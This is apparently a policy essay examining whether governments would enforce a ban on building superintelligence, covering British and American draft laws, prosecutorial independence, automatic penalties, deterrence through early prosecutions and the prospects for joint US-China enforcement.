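President Trump has opposed strict limits on AI. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", Global News reports. On 29 September leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. NDTV Profit reported that the accord covered internal controls and outside auditors but had no legal force.

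The bill from Sanders and Casar would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Axios wrote in September that support for the bill was unclear and that the issue did not divide politicians neatly into left and right. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have both opposed new data centres. The British government has declined to support Sobel's bill.

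Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that American laboratories slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed, according to Tom's Hardware. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, though he also said that laboratories running unsafe experiments should shut down. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so companies that sincerely want a slower pace could benefit from a law that binds everyone.

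But none of these leaders asked for prison sentences. The Los Angeles Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers the laboratories were seeking an exemption from liability, which he opposed. The political fund Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Legislators who voted for a ban or wanted it enforced could expect the fund to oppose them at the next election.

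### Taking the decision away from politicians

A government can make a ban more believable by giving enforcement to people who would not suffer politically for it. To control inflation, many countries similarly let independent central banks set interest rates, so that ministers could not cut them before an election.

ControlAI's draft leaves enforcement with the Home Secretary, a cabinet minister. The minister may, but need not, authorise an inspection, order a company to suspend its work, or issue an emergency direction if an AI system comes close to threatening national security. The minister may delegate these powers to a public authority but remains responsible and can still use them directly. By contrast, the minister must seek a worldwide ban and help convene a meeting of ministers from other countries at least twice a year. Under this wording, a court could order a reluctant minister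 to negotiate, but it would be much harder for it to order an inspection.

Prosecutors are formally more independent than ministers, but this may not be enough to ensure that they prosecute. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into the arms manufacturer BAE Systems' deal with Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. The House of Lords ruled in 2008 that the office's director had acted lawfully, since he was entitled to weigh the danger to British lives. A future director might hear the same argument about an AI company that worked for the intelligence services.

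In the United States the president can dismiss the Attorney General, so a ban could also let state attorneys general sue companies that break it. State attorneys general belong to both parties and answer to their own voters, and the lawsuits of 2026 suggest that some would sue. But states cannot prosecute federal crimes, so Congress would have to give them civil powers or let them pass their own criminal bans.

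Independence has drawbacks. Officials who could close a country's most valuable company without ministers' consent would hold great power, and voters could not easily remove them. They might also keep enforcing a ban after the evidence had changed, for instance if researchers learned how to control a superintelligence.

### Rules that bind the state

A government that bans private research may want to continue its own. Companies would then suspect that the law was meant to give the state a monopoly, and other countries would have little reason to join the ban.

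The prohibitions in ControlAI's draft expressly bind the Crown, which in law includes government departments and the armed forces. But the part containing the penalties, inspections and suspension notices has no such clause, and British courts assume that a statute binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. The Ministry of Defence could therefore break the law by automating AI research, yet inspectors might have no right to enter its laboratories. Even if they had that right, the Home Secretary would have to send them to investigate a cabinet colleague's department.

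Parliament could fix this by extending the clause to the whole Act and letting a committee or a judge order inspections of government sites. But the officials who ran a secret project would still control access to it, and might argue that national security required keeping inspectors out.

### Can a penalty be automatic?

A legislature can also write a penalty that takes effect automatically, but the executive may still decline to enforce it, as happened with TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it by January 2025. Companies that kept distributing the app faced a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, which only the Attorney General could collect. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and the deadline passed without a sale. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that order repeatedly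 until investors took over the American business in January 2026.

Automatic rules work better when nobody has to act against the offender. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any of the main parties bring back United Nations sanctions by declaring that Iran had seriously breached the agreement. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning a month later, although they objected and could still ignore them.

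The American AI bill has one feature of this kind. Its pause would start immediately and end only when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. A president who disliked the pause could not end it by doing nothing. Companies would also need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. If charters expired every year, and cloud companies could sell large amounts of compute only to customers with a valid one, a developer that broke the rules would lose access to that compute unless an official intervened. The president could still order prosecutors not to pursue suppliers that broke the rule, as happened with TikTok, but many suppliers might be unwilling to rely on a promise that the next president could withdraw.

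### Why the first cases matter

The first prosecutions would show companies how serious the government was. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, modelled a similar problem, in which a shop chain faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting the first competitor costs more than tolerating it, but earns the chain a reputation that keeps the others away. A prosecutor might likewise bring an expensive first case to discourage later offences. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department would have to consider whether to make an example of a reckless AI company.

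A prosecutor who wanted an easy conviction would charge a small company that had clearly exceeded a compute limit. That would frighten other small companies, but the largest might conclude that they were safe. Convicting a leading laboratory would be a stronger deterrent, but an acquittal could make the law look weak. As a compromise, the prosecutor could first bring a modest charge against a large company, such as refusing an inspection, which is easy to prove and carries a penalty that a government would be willing to impose.

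### Would the United States and China enforce a ban together?

A shared ban would remove the main reason for backing down, because neither country would fall behind the other by prosecuting its own companies. Each government would also have a reason to keep prosecuting them, because if the other country's inspectors found a forbidden training run, that country could resume its own research.

Suppose the shared ban is worth one unit a year to each government, and a secret project would bring five units before the other side discovered it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a permanent ban is worth ten units, so a government would prefer to keep it. If the government expects the agreement to collapse after two years, the ban is worth only about 1.7 units, and the government does better by cheating. An agreement is therefore much easier to enforce when both sides expect it to last.

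The two governments' beliefs about superintelligence matter even more. If leaders think it would escape anyone's control, a secret project has no value to them, and they have good reason to stop one on their own territory. If they think the first country to build it would dominate the world, the gain from cheating could outweigh any benefit from the ban, and the other side might have no chance to respond. Both governments would have to be convinced of the danger, and each would have to believe the other was convinced too.

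There are some grounds for optimism. Sanders compares the task to Cold War nuclear arms control, Global News reports. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases while the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Reuters.

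China has also shown that it will hurt profitable technology companies. In November 2020 it stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, in which people earn a digital currency by running power-hungry computers. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about a third in June to zero in July, then returned to about a fifth by September, apparently because miners were working in secret. China was willing to enforce a ban on a lucrative use of computers, but much of the activity survived. Losing Bitcoin miners also did not weaken China's army against foreign rivals.

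The case against expecting joint enforcement is at least as strong. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a later president can withdraw from it. President Trump took the United States out of the Iran agreement in 2018. In 2019 he accused Russia of cheating on the 1987 missile treaty and withdrew from that too. Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China would have to consider whether the next American president would keep any promise on AI.

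The United States would have as much reason to doubt China. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and journalists there could not safely report that a favoured company had escaped punishment. A government can also sign a ban and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. American inspectors could watch large Chinese data centres, but they would have to trust Chinese police to deal with smaller projects.

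Both governments might still enforce the ban against some offenders. Each would be willing to prosecute private groups on its own territory, because an independent project would threaten it too. They would be much less willing to let foreigners inspect their military laboratories. A joint ban could therefore work quite well against companies and criminals while leaving each side unsure whether the other's military was complying.
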